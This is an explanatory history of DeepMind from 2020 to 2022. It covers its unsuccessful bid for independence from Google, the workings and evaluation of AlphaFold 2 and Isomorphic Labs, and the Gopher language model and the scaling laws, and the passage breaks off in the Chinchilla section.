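# DeepMind from AlphaFold 2 to language models, 2020 to 2022

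## DeepMind, its owner Google and the failed talks on independence

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London that belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google. It became famous in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper later won a Nobel prize for its program AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Between November 2020 and September 2022, the laboratory presented the second version of AlphaFold, ended a long and unsuccessful attempt to gain legal independence from Google, and turned towards language models, the kind of AI that now runs chatbots.

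Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for the magazine *1843*, that the investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Hassabis had spent much of the previous year working on the terms, under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity and a panel called the Ethics Board would control any AGI it built.

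DeepMind's early systems were neural networks that learned by reinforcement learning. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. The parameters start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to make the output slightly better. In reinforcement learning, the system tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Games suit this method because they keep score and a computer can play them very fast. Hassabis called them the "perfect proving ground" in an interview at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). One DeepMind program learned by itself to play the Atari game Breakout, including how to bounce the ball into the space behind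 the blocks. But Hodson noted that the program failed if the bat was even slightly higher on the screen. Most tasks outside games also offer no score to learn from.

In 2020 OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, presented GPT-3, a system that drew little on work with games. It was a language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. This training needs no outside score because the text itself contains the right answer. GPT-3 was a transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. A transformer weighs how each token relates to other tokens, a step called attention, so it can use a noun several sentences back to interpret a pronoun. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its size and training on text gave it a kind of generality. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate, answer questions or do simple sums, though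 nobody had trained it for each task separately.

Alphabet paid for DeepMind's research throughout. The table gives figures from DeepMind's UK accounts, in millions of pounds. The 2019 and 2020 figures are as reported in TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021), and the 2021 and 2022 figures come from DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023).

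| Year | Revenue | Costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 265 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | +44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | +102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | +61 |

DeepMind's move into profit in 2020 is less impressive than it looks, because its customers were Alphabet and its subsidiaries, so the group set the price of its research. Google had also waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019 (Thomson, 2020, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*). Anyone who wanted DeepMind to be independent had to explain where it would get a billion pounds a year.

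### What the founders wanted and why Google refused

The founders held that no single corporation should control AGI. They reasoned that if AGI was as powerful as they expected, whoever controlled it would hold a kind of power that no company had held before, and a company's directors answer to its shareholders. The present executives may mean their promises, but executives leave and strategies change, so a promise that is to outlast them needs a legal body that the owner cannot overrule.

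In the year before the sale, Hodson reported, DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which placed DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under the Ethics Board. One source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. If this description is accurate, the board has very little to control until somebody declares that AGI exists. Until then, the owner still makes the decisions about products, customers, budgets and staff that shape what the laboratory becomes. That may be one reason why the founders spent the following years asking for more independence.

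The fullest account of what they asked for is *How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist* (2026), an excerpt by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby published in the magazine *Colossus*. One proposal was a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority was five, so neither side could outvote the other without the support of at least two independents. This would have stopped Google from imposing a decision on its own and DeepMind from ignoring Google. But DeepMind and Alphabet together had six votes, so the independents could not have blocked a decision both supported, even a mistaken one.

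A second, more radical proposal would have made DeepMind what the founders called a "global interest company", limited by guarantee. In British law such a company has no shares. Instead it has members, who promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails. Many charities take this form. DeepMind would have had no shareholders to demand a return and no shares for a buyer to acquire. But it also could not have raised money by selling shares, and its costs were growing every year.

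The founders therefore planned to raise $5 billion outside Google, and in 2018 the talks reached a term sheet, an outline of a deal, with $15 billion of funding from Google. That was twenty-five times what Google had paid for the company four years earlier. It would have lasted about fifteen years at DeepMind's 2019 rate of spending, and fewer than nine at the 2021 rate. The most advanced version of the plan would thus have made DeepMind legally independent of Google but still reliant on its money. A long commitment might have been enough if the contract had bound Google to pay regardless of what DeepMind decided. But the money would still have run out, at a time when the founders' own forecasts implied higher stakes and more expensive computers.

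Google also had sensible reasons to refuse. AI was central to search and cloud computing, the businesses its future depended on, and Google would have been handing a core technology to a body it did not control. It also distrusted independent directors. An outside director with no stake in the company gains little when a bold decision turns out well but is publicly embarrassed when one turns out badly, and so has a strong incentive to put their own reputation first. On this view, giving eminent outsiders control of AGI would replace one private interest with another in the name of the public good. Google told DeepMind that a non-profit structure made no sense given how much money Google had already put in, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarised reporting by Parmy Olson in the *Wall Street Journal*.

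### The end of the talks

Mallaby's excerpt follows the negotiations only as far as 2019, and there is little public record of the next two years. CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, a copy of entries in the UK companies register, shows that Alphabet ceased to be the registered controller on 4 November 2019 and that DeepMind Holdings Limited owns the shares. This was probably a rearrangement inside the group rather than a step towards independence, since the accounts for 2022 still name Google LLC as an intermediate parent. In December 2019 Suleyman announced a move to a policy job at Google. The waived loan and the jump in internal revenue date from the same period. These sources don't show what the negotiators offered one another, or why a term sheet with a figure as large as $15 billion did not lead to a deal.

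DeepMind's managers told staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over, and Parmy Olson first reported this in the *Wall Street Journal* in May. The options had included a partial spin-out and a non-profit legal form, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote at the time that DeepMind had given up seeking an independent legal structure and more control over research decisions. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work. Olson's report did not establish what had become of the older Ethics Board.

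A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group" over the years and now enjoyed "both operational autonomy and Alphabet’s full support". This was probably accurate, but the founders had asked for independence that the company's owner could not revoke. Operational autonomy let DeepMind choose its research from day to day only for as long as its owner allowed it.

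By 2022 the legal entity called DeepMind had little to do with control, as its own filings show. In its accounts for that year, DeepMind stated that its workforce was "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies". None of the founders was a director. Google LLC had given a written assurance of financial support for at least twelve months, which is routine for a subsidiary but falls far short of a $15 billion commitment.

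### Whether a legal structure could have secured safety

Before the talks ended, Google and DeepMind had both tried weaker forms of outside oversight. When DeepMind set up a health division in 2016, Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent figures from British health care and technology to oversee its use of patient data. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 over fears that the panel was window-dressing. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed; DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than Bracken allowed, because its members could speak freely in public. In November 2018 Google absorbed the health division, which the panel had no means of stopping, and the panel closed. DeepMind gave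 its partner hospitals three days' notice. The episode is a little awkward for the founders' side, because Suleyman apparently refused the panel the same powers he was seeking for independent directors overseeing Google.

Google's own external advisory council on AI ethics, announced in March 2019, was shorter-lived. Google dissolved it nine days later, after more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The episode gives sceptics of outside directors some support, since a dispute over its membership ended the council before it had considered any questions. But neither body had any legal power. At most, the two cases show that advisory bodies are weak, which was the premise of the founders' argument.

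OpenAI provided a fairer test, because its non-profit board had full legal authority over the company and no duty to maximise profit. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to make the decision but could not enforce it, because the staff could leave and Microsoft had the money and computers to take them on.

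It is unclear how far this applies to DeepMind. OpenAI's directors acted against a leader whom the staff wanted to keep. A DeepMind board resisting Google might well have had the staff's support, since Hodson found in 2019 that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to the parent company. But Google owned the computers, and no London company limited by guarantee could have trained a large model without them or those of another tech giant. The OpenAI case therefore counts heavily against the idea that legal authority is enough for control, but it does not settle whether such authority would have been worthless to DeepMind. A right of veto is easier to defend than a power to dismiss, because the holder only has to refuse.

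In April 2023, with Google under pressure from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Alphabet also stopped counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the ventures it reports separately from Google, and moved it into central corporate costs (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). DeepMind's accounts for 2023 record that the merger had "no impact on the operations of the company", which DeepMind could say because it was by then a provider of research services to its owner. The merger is the clearest case in which the proposed nine-member board would have changed who had to agree, because Google would have needed either DeepMind's consent or the votes of two independent members. The outcome would not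 necessarily have been safer. A separate DeepMind might have continued with slower science, or it might have raced OpenAI itself, with Google Brain as a third competitor.

Events in 2025 and 2026 bear more directly on the founders' fear that promises would not last. In 2018, after protests over a defence contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal after months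 of internal lobbying. In May a group of London staff began a drive for union recognition, seeking through labour law the leverage that the founders had sought through company law. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through the state conciliation service instead.

An independent DeepMind would not necessarily have refused the Pentagon. Its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, while Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Independence made it possible for Anthropic to refuse, but its leaders still had to choose to do so and accept the consequences.

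Control of DeepMind changed again on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody was named chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and absorbed the laboratory further into the company. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

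Google published messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis under the title *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". If he was right, the moment for which DeepMind and Google wrote the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was also close, but neither he nor Pichai mentioned the Ethics Board in the messages.

The departures that summer are fairly weak evidence about governance. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and Jumper left for Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper. According to Fortune (2026), current and former staff attributed the exits to rich offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. Some also regretted that work on Gemini had displaced open-ended science. Most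 of these pressures would also have affected an independent DeepMind, and if it had no shares to offer, it would have struggled more than Google did to match rivals' pay.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day of the reshuffle. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that his new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation with Google as an investor. Dean said it might take decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". He evidently thought that legal form still mattered, and Google was willing to fund a public benefit corporation once it was outside the group and did not hold Gemini.

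Hassabis told Mallaby that he now regards the talks as futile. That could mean that Google was never going to agree, or that the structure would not have worked even if Google had. The first reading fits the outcome, though a term sheet that included $15 billion suggests that agreement was once closer than it now looks. Sam Altman's firing and return as OpenAI's chief executive over five days in November 2023 gives some support to the second, but DeepMind never tried the structure, so the claim that it would have failed there is conjecture.

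Hassabis also has an interest in the verdict. He stayed, took charge of the merged laboratory in 2023, and is now an officer of the company he once tried to remove AGI from. If the structure could have worked, giving it up was a serious loss and he would have to explain why he did not leave over it, whereas if it was hopeless from the start, staying and using his influence was the sensible course. Insiders told The Information that he had considered leaving before the merger and was "deeply frustrated" after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*. None of this makes the verdict insincere, and writing off years of his own effort cannot have been pleasant. But influence from inside depends on one's position, and since August 2026 the person who runs the laboratory has reported to Pichai.

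## AlphaFold 2 and Isomorphic Labs: was protein structure prediction solved?

In November 2020, while the talks with Google continued, DeepMind announced the result on protein structure that later won Hassabis and Jumper their Nobel prize. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Cells use twenty common kinds, and biochemists call each link in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. An antibody, for instance, can grip a virus because part of its surface fits the virus closely. Reading the order of the amino acids from a gene is quick and cheap, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take years. By 2021 biologists had measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Christian Anfinsen had won a Nobel prize in 1972 for work implying that the sequence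 alone should determine the shape, but for nearly fifty years nobody found a reliable way to predict the shape from the sequence.

### The CASP contest

Researchers measure progress on this problem in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect about 100 proteins whose structures laboratories are measuring or have just measured but not published. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predicted shapes, which independent assessors compare with the measured ones. Nobody can look up the answers or adjust a program until it reproduces them. This is especially important for neural networks, which can fit known data very well and then fail on new data. The contest can only use proteins whose shapes somebody has managed to measure, so it leaves out many floppy proteins.

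The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the share of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. GDT is the average of the four shares. If 70% of residues are within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and 100% within 8, the score is (70 + 85 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 87.5. AlQuraishi (2020), a computational biologist who works on the same problem, writes in his essay *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that a random prediction gets about 20 and a roughly correct overall shape about 50. A prediction scores above 90 only if the small details are also right.

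### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching public databases for related sequences, often versions of the same protein in other species. It lines them up in a table called an alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The most useful information is in columns that change together. *CASP14* (2020), a blog post by a doctoral student who attended the conference, gives a simple example. Suppose a negatively charged amino acid sits next to a positively charged one in the folded protein, though the two are far apart along the chain. Their attraction helps hold the shape. If a mutation makes the first positive, the two repel each other, and evolution favours a second mutation that makes the other negative. So when two positions change together across many species, they probably touch.

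Earlier programs, including the first AlphaFold of 2018, reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions, predicted distances from those statistics, and then used a separate procedure to find a shape that matched the distances. AlphaFold 2 uses a single network to go from the alignment to the coordinates of the atoms, so training could adjust every part of it to reduce the error in the final shape.

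The first and larger part of the network, the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 blocks that works on two tables of numbers. One represents the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues and comes to represent how the two lie relative to each other. Each block updates both tables, partly through attention, as in a transformer. To pass information from the alignment to the pair table, the network multiplies the numbers for positions i and j in each sequence and adds up the products over all the sequences. Positions that vary together therefore affect the entry for i and j. The pair table in turn influences which positions the network weighs most heavily when it next processes the alignment. A better estimate of which residues are close makes the mutations easier to interpret, which further improves the estimate.

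The pair table also has to be geometrically consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart. The entries are not literally distances, and no rule in the Evoformer enforces this limit. But DeepMind made consistency much easier to learn by arranging the calculation around triangles, so that the network updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C.

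The second part, the structure module, produces the protein's shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point and face the same way, and the module shifts and turns them over several rounds. At this stage it does not enforce the bonds between neighbours in the chain, so it can correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone.

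The network then feeds its output back in and repeats the calculation, making four passes in all. Afterwards, a conventional physics program removes impossible bonds and overlaps, though this does not make the structure more accurate. The network also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurately the residue is placed relative to its surroundings. Users treat scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 70 as low.

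DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited since the 1970s. Because this is not much data for a large network, the researchers used a trained version to predict the structures of about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on these and the measured structures.

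### What happened at CASP14

AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 at CASP14, the 2020 contest. AlQuraishi had not expected most targets to pass 90 until the late 2020s. The program made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. CASP ranks groups by the sum of their z-scores over the targets. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a prediction lies above the average of all groups. AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0, and the next group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, had 90.8.

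A z-score only compares a program with its rivals, so the errors in ångströms are a better measure of accuracy. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of residues in each protein; with every residue included, AlphaFold 2's median was about 1.6, by AlQuraishi's count. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those were for proteins that form part of a larger complex, and laboratories had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used on flexible proteins.

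The contest entry was not fully automatic. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020) listed several manual interventions in their conference slides, *AlphaFold 2*. They folded one very long protein in four parts and then joined them, and they added five sequences by hand to the alignment for ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. They reported that a version trained after the contest could fold the long protein without help. These few interventions can't explain a lead of this size, and other groups were free to intervene too.

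Perhaps the best evidence came from FoxB, a bacterial protein whose structure nobody had yet worked out. Henning Tidow's group had spent about two years on it. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters the rays but loses the phases, which are also needed to reconstruct the protein's shape. A good enough model of the protein can supply the missing phases, a technique called molecular replacement. Using AlphaFold 2's prediction as the model, the group solved the structure in hours.

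### The code and the database

AlQuraishi complained in 2020 that DeepMind's conference talk "barely resembled a methods talk". DeepMind addressed the complaint in July 2021 by publishing the full method and code. That month it also opened a free database of predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). The database began with about 360,000 structures from 21 organisms, including humans, and grew to 214 million in 2022, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by DeepMind staff. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 structures for version 6, and by September 2026 the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* home page listed more than 260 million.

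The number of entries is a poor measure of how many are accurate. Porta-Pardo, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, estimated that structural coverage of human proteins rose from 48% to 76%. That is a large gain, but the 48% already included models based on similar proteins. Only 36% of the residues in human proteins have very high confidence scores, partly because many of these proteins contain stretches with no fixed shape.

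### What the word "solved" covers

The argument began with a claim in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), where Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, said that the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins". The organisers argued that they had posed a well-defined question for 26 years, how to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and that a program had now answered it about as well as a laboratory could. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets. At that level, the remaining differences are about the size of experimental error, so a higher score would not necessarily mean a better prediction.

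AlQuraishi defended the word "solved" by distinguishing science from engineering. In a scientific problem, nobody knows whether a route to the answer exists, whereas in an engineering problem, competent people know which pieces they need, even if assembling them takes enormous effort. He argued that AlphaFold 2 had moved most of structure prediction from science to engineering. On this view, a long list of exceptions does not count against the claim, because nothing in biology would ever count as solved if every exception had to be resolved first.

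The structural biologists who objected needed to know more about proteins in cells than AlphaFold 2 could predict. Most proteins work in complexes with others, and some take their shape only when bound to their partners. Many work by switching between several shapes, but AlphaFold 2 normally returns one. Its output also leaves out drugs, metals and other bound molecules, although it often shapes a binding site as if the usual metal were there, because it was trained on structures that contained one. AlphaFold 2 is also poor at predicting the effects of mutations. Changing a single amino acid barely alters the alignment of related sequences it relies on, so the predicted shape may hardly change even when the real protein would unfold. AlphaMissense, which DeepMind released in 2023, rates how likely such a change is to cause disease but doesn't predict the altered shape. AlphaFold 2's accuracy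 also drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, not how the chain folds into it, although newspapers often wrote that DeepMind had solved "protein folding". The network produces intermediate shapes as it calculates, but a real protein doesn't necessarily pass through them. AlQuraishi agreed that how proteins fold remained an open problem, and that solving it could take five years or a hundred.

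People disagreed less about the facts than the argument suggests. CASP called protein complexes "a next frontier" in its statement, and Jumper and colleagues listed complexes and changes of shape as future work on their last slide. The disagreement is mainly about whether "the protein structure problem" means the question that CASP set or the one that biologists would like answered. "Largely solved" was a fair description of CASP's question in 2020, provided the qualifiers "largely" and "single proteins" are kept.

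### Later checks against experiments

Even for single proteins, one contest was too small a test of whether predictions match experiments. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared 102 predictions with maps of electron density. These maps are a more direct product of an X-ray experiment than the models of atoms that researchers fit to them. The team computed the maps without using the published models, so that mistakes in those models could not count against AlphaFold. The predictions had a mean correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published models.

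The team also compared pairs of experimental structures in which the same protein had been crystallised in different ways. The median difference within a pair was 0.6 ångströms, against 1.0 between a prediction and the published structure. Much of the extra error came from a gentle distortion across the whole protein, but some was local. About 7% of predicted side chains clearly contradicted the data, compared with 2% for the pairs of experiments. The rate was also 7% among residues highlighted in the original papers, often for their function. These errors matter for drug design because a drug usually touches the side chains.

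The confidence scores turned out to be informative but not a guarantee, as the figures from Terwilliger and colleagues show.

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Residues off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

These proteins were probably harder than average. They came from a set of 215 whose structures laboratories had worked out without molecular replacement, most likely because no known structure was similar enough to help. But Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that when Terwilliger's group used AlphaFold predictions as the starting models for the same 215, molecular replacement worked for 208. So the predictions made the experiment far easier, even though they were too inaccurate to replace it. Terwilliger and colleagues call them "exceptionally useful hypotheses", which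 seems right and is a weaker claim than saying they match experiment.

### What the successors added

Progress since 2020 supports AlQuraishi's engineering argument fairly well. In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version trained on protein complexes. One group used AlphaFold with a rival program to screen 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins and found 1,505 previously unidentified interactions. In March 2026 the public database added 1.7 million predicted complexes. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* describes a slime-mould protein that looked disordered as a single chain, but when it was modelled as a pair, the two copies intertwined into a stable shape.

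In 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented AlphaFold 3, which extended prediction to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. That October, Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel prize in chemistry for protein structure prediction. Baker, the runner-up at CASP14, received the other half for designing new proteins.

DeepMind now has competition in protein structure prediction. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute in California, released ESMFold2 with an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub's researchers found that ESMFold2 was better than AlphaFold 3 on complexes, including antibodies bound to their targets, according to *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026). Martin Steinegger, a biologist interviewed for the article, wanted to know how well it does on proteins very unlike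 known ones, where the first ESMFold had been weak.

Changes of shape have proved harder to predict. Researchers can often get AlphaFold 2 to produce alternative shapes by giving it only part of the alignment, but a list of possible shapes does not show how often the protein adopts each one or what makes it switch. AlQuraishi had wondered whether this problem would count as engineering, and it is still the weakest part of his case.

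### Isomorphic Labs

In 2021, the year it refused DeepMind's request for independence, Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs as a separate company to build on AlphaFold and transform drug discovery, with Hassabis as chief executive. In a statement by Isomorphic Labs (2026), Hassabis recalled that the company was founded on the conviction that AI could model biology "at the most fundamental molecular level". Unlike DeepMind, Isomorphic has taken on outside shareholders. It raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. Alphabet invested again in the last round.

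Its main product so far is a proprietary system called IsoDDE. On the test cases least like its training data, IsoDDE placed a small molecule correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller on familiar structures. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which AlphaFold 2 was not designed to do. This is real progress on one of the structural biologists' main objections, but IsoDDE's predictions still need laboratory testing because it misplaces the molecule in about half of the hardest cases.

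A better protein structure also leaves much of the work of developing a drug undone. The molecule has to bind to its target while avoiding the thousands of other proteins in the body. It must last long enough to reach the right tissue, without doing serious harm. The target has to matter in the disease, and many drugs fail because it doesn't. Structure prediction helps mostly with binding, early in this process. Much of the rest becomes clear only from tests in animals and patients.

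Isomorphic's drugs have not yet reached patients. In January 2026 Hassabis said he expected the first clinical trials by the end of the year. In early November the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said it had not yet begun testing drugs in people (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). Two weeks later Hassabis declined to give a new date, but said that regulatory submissions were on track, more than 20 programmes were under way and there would be more to announce in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by then.

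Jaderberg had written in September that "our hypothesis has been proven". If the hypothesis is that software can find promising molecules quickly, the company's preclinical results may well support it, but Isomorphic did not publish the underlying data with its funding announcement or name its first candidate. Drug companies have still paid to work with it, which is evidence that its predictions are useful to chemists. Eli Lilly and Novartis gave $45 million and $37.5 million upfront in 2024, with further sums tied to milestones. Johnson & Johnson joined them in January 2026, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a collaboration with MSD, the American company Merck & Co., on 19 November. Trials will have to show whether the resulting molecules help patients. A first trial in 2027 would mainly test which doses are safe, and approval normally comes several years later.

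## Gopher, Chinchilla and Gato: how far does scale lead?

DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2 for a single problem, but the laboratory's goal was AGI. In late 2021 and early 2022 it presented three far more general systems. Gopher and Chinchilla were language models, and Gato was one network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. They contributed to a debate, partly inside DeepMind, about whether AGI mainly needed larger versions of such systems.

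### Three views of the route to AGI

David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and three DeepMind colleagues made the case for reinforcement learning in *Reward is enough* (2021). They argued that an agent learning to maximise a single reward in a rich enough world would acquire all the abilities that people call intelligence, because each one helps it earn more reward. A squirrel that wants only food still has to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and keep other squirrels away from them. On this view, researchers don't need a separate goal for language, memory or social skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from wins and losses alone, was a good example. But the paper offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, so learning this way might take too long to be practical.

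Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and a senior author of the Gato paper, wrote on Twitter in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He added that models still had to become bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory, more kinds of input and better data. His list went beyond size, but he thought that no basic idea was missing, much as AlQuraishi thought that AlphaFold 2 had turned protein structure prediction from science into engineering.

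The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that a basic idea was missing, because these networks learn which words and images tend to occur together without forming a reliable model of the world or handling abstract rules as a computer program does. He argued that more data would make their mistakes rarer but would not remove the cause. In *Scientific American* that year, he pointed to Gato's captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher, one of which was "A man throwing a baseball at a pitcher on a baseball field". Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. AlphaFold 2 gave this view a little support, since DeepMind had built some geometry into its design instead of just enlarging a standard transformer.

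### Gopher

Gopher was DeepMind's first test of scale in language. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six transformers with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters, of which Gopher was the largest. Its parameters and the working numbers for training them took up 2.5 terabytes, while each processor core had 16 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers had to split the model across many chips. All six models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code, so any difference between them came from their size and the extra computing it required.

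The team found published results from other language models for 124 of its 152 test tasks, and Gopher was better on 100 of those tasks. One of the main tests was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and Gopher scored 60.0%, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

Gopher's model card, a standard summary of a model's features, dates the model to December 2020, a year before DeepMind published the Gopher paper alongside work on the risks of language models. In September 2021, a panel of forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 57.1% by June 2022. Gopher, which was capable of 60%, was already nine months old when they made that prediction.

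Greater size helped most with knowledge. On a reading test for high-school students, accuracy rose from 30.6% with 7.1 billion parameters to 71.6% with 280 billion. In fact-checking, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from claims that the given evidence could not settle. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models knew more facts without necessarily understanding misinformation more deeply. Size helped little with mathematics and logic, and Gopher did worse on high-school mathematics than a smaller model in the family. The researchers thought it "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs" on some kinds of mathematical and logical problems.

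### Chinchilla and the scaling laws

Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. This was normal at the time, partly because of OpenAI's work in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss fell smoothly and predictably with more parameters, data or compute. Loss measures prediction error and is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They estimated that, for a training compute budget C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use a model more than five times larger but less than twice as much data.

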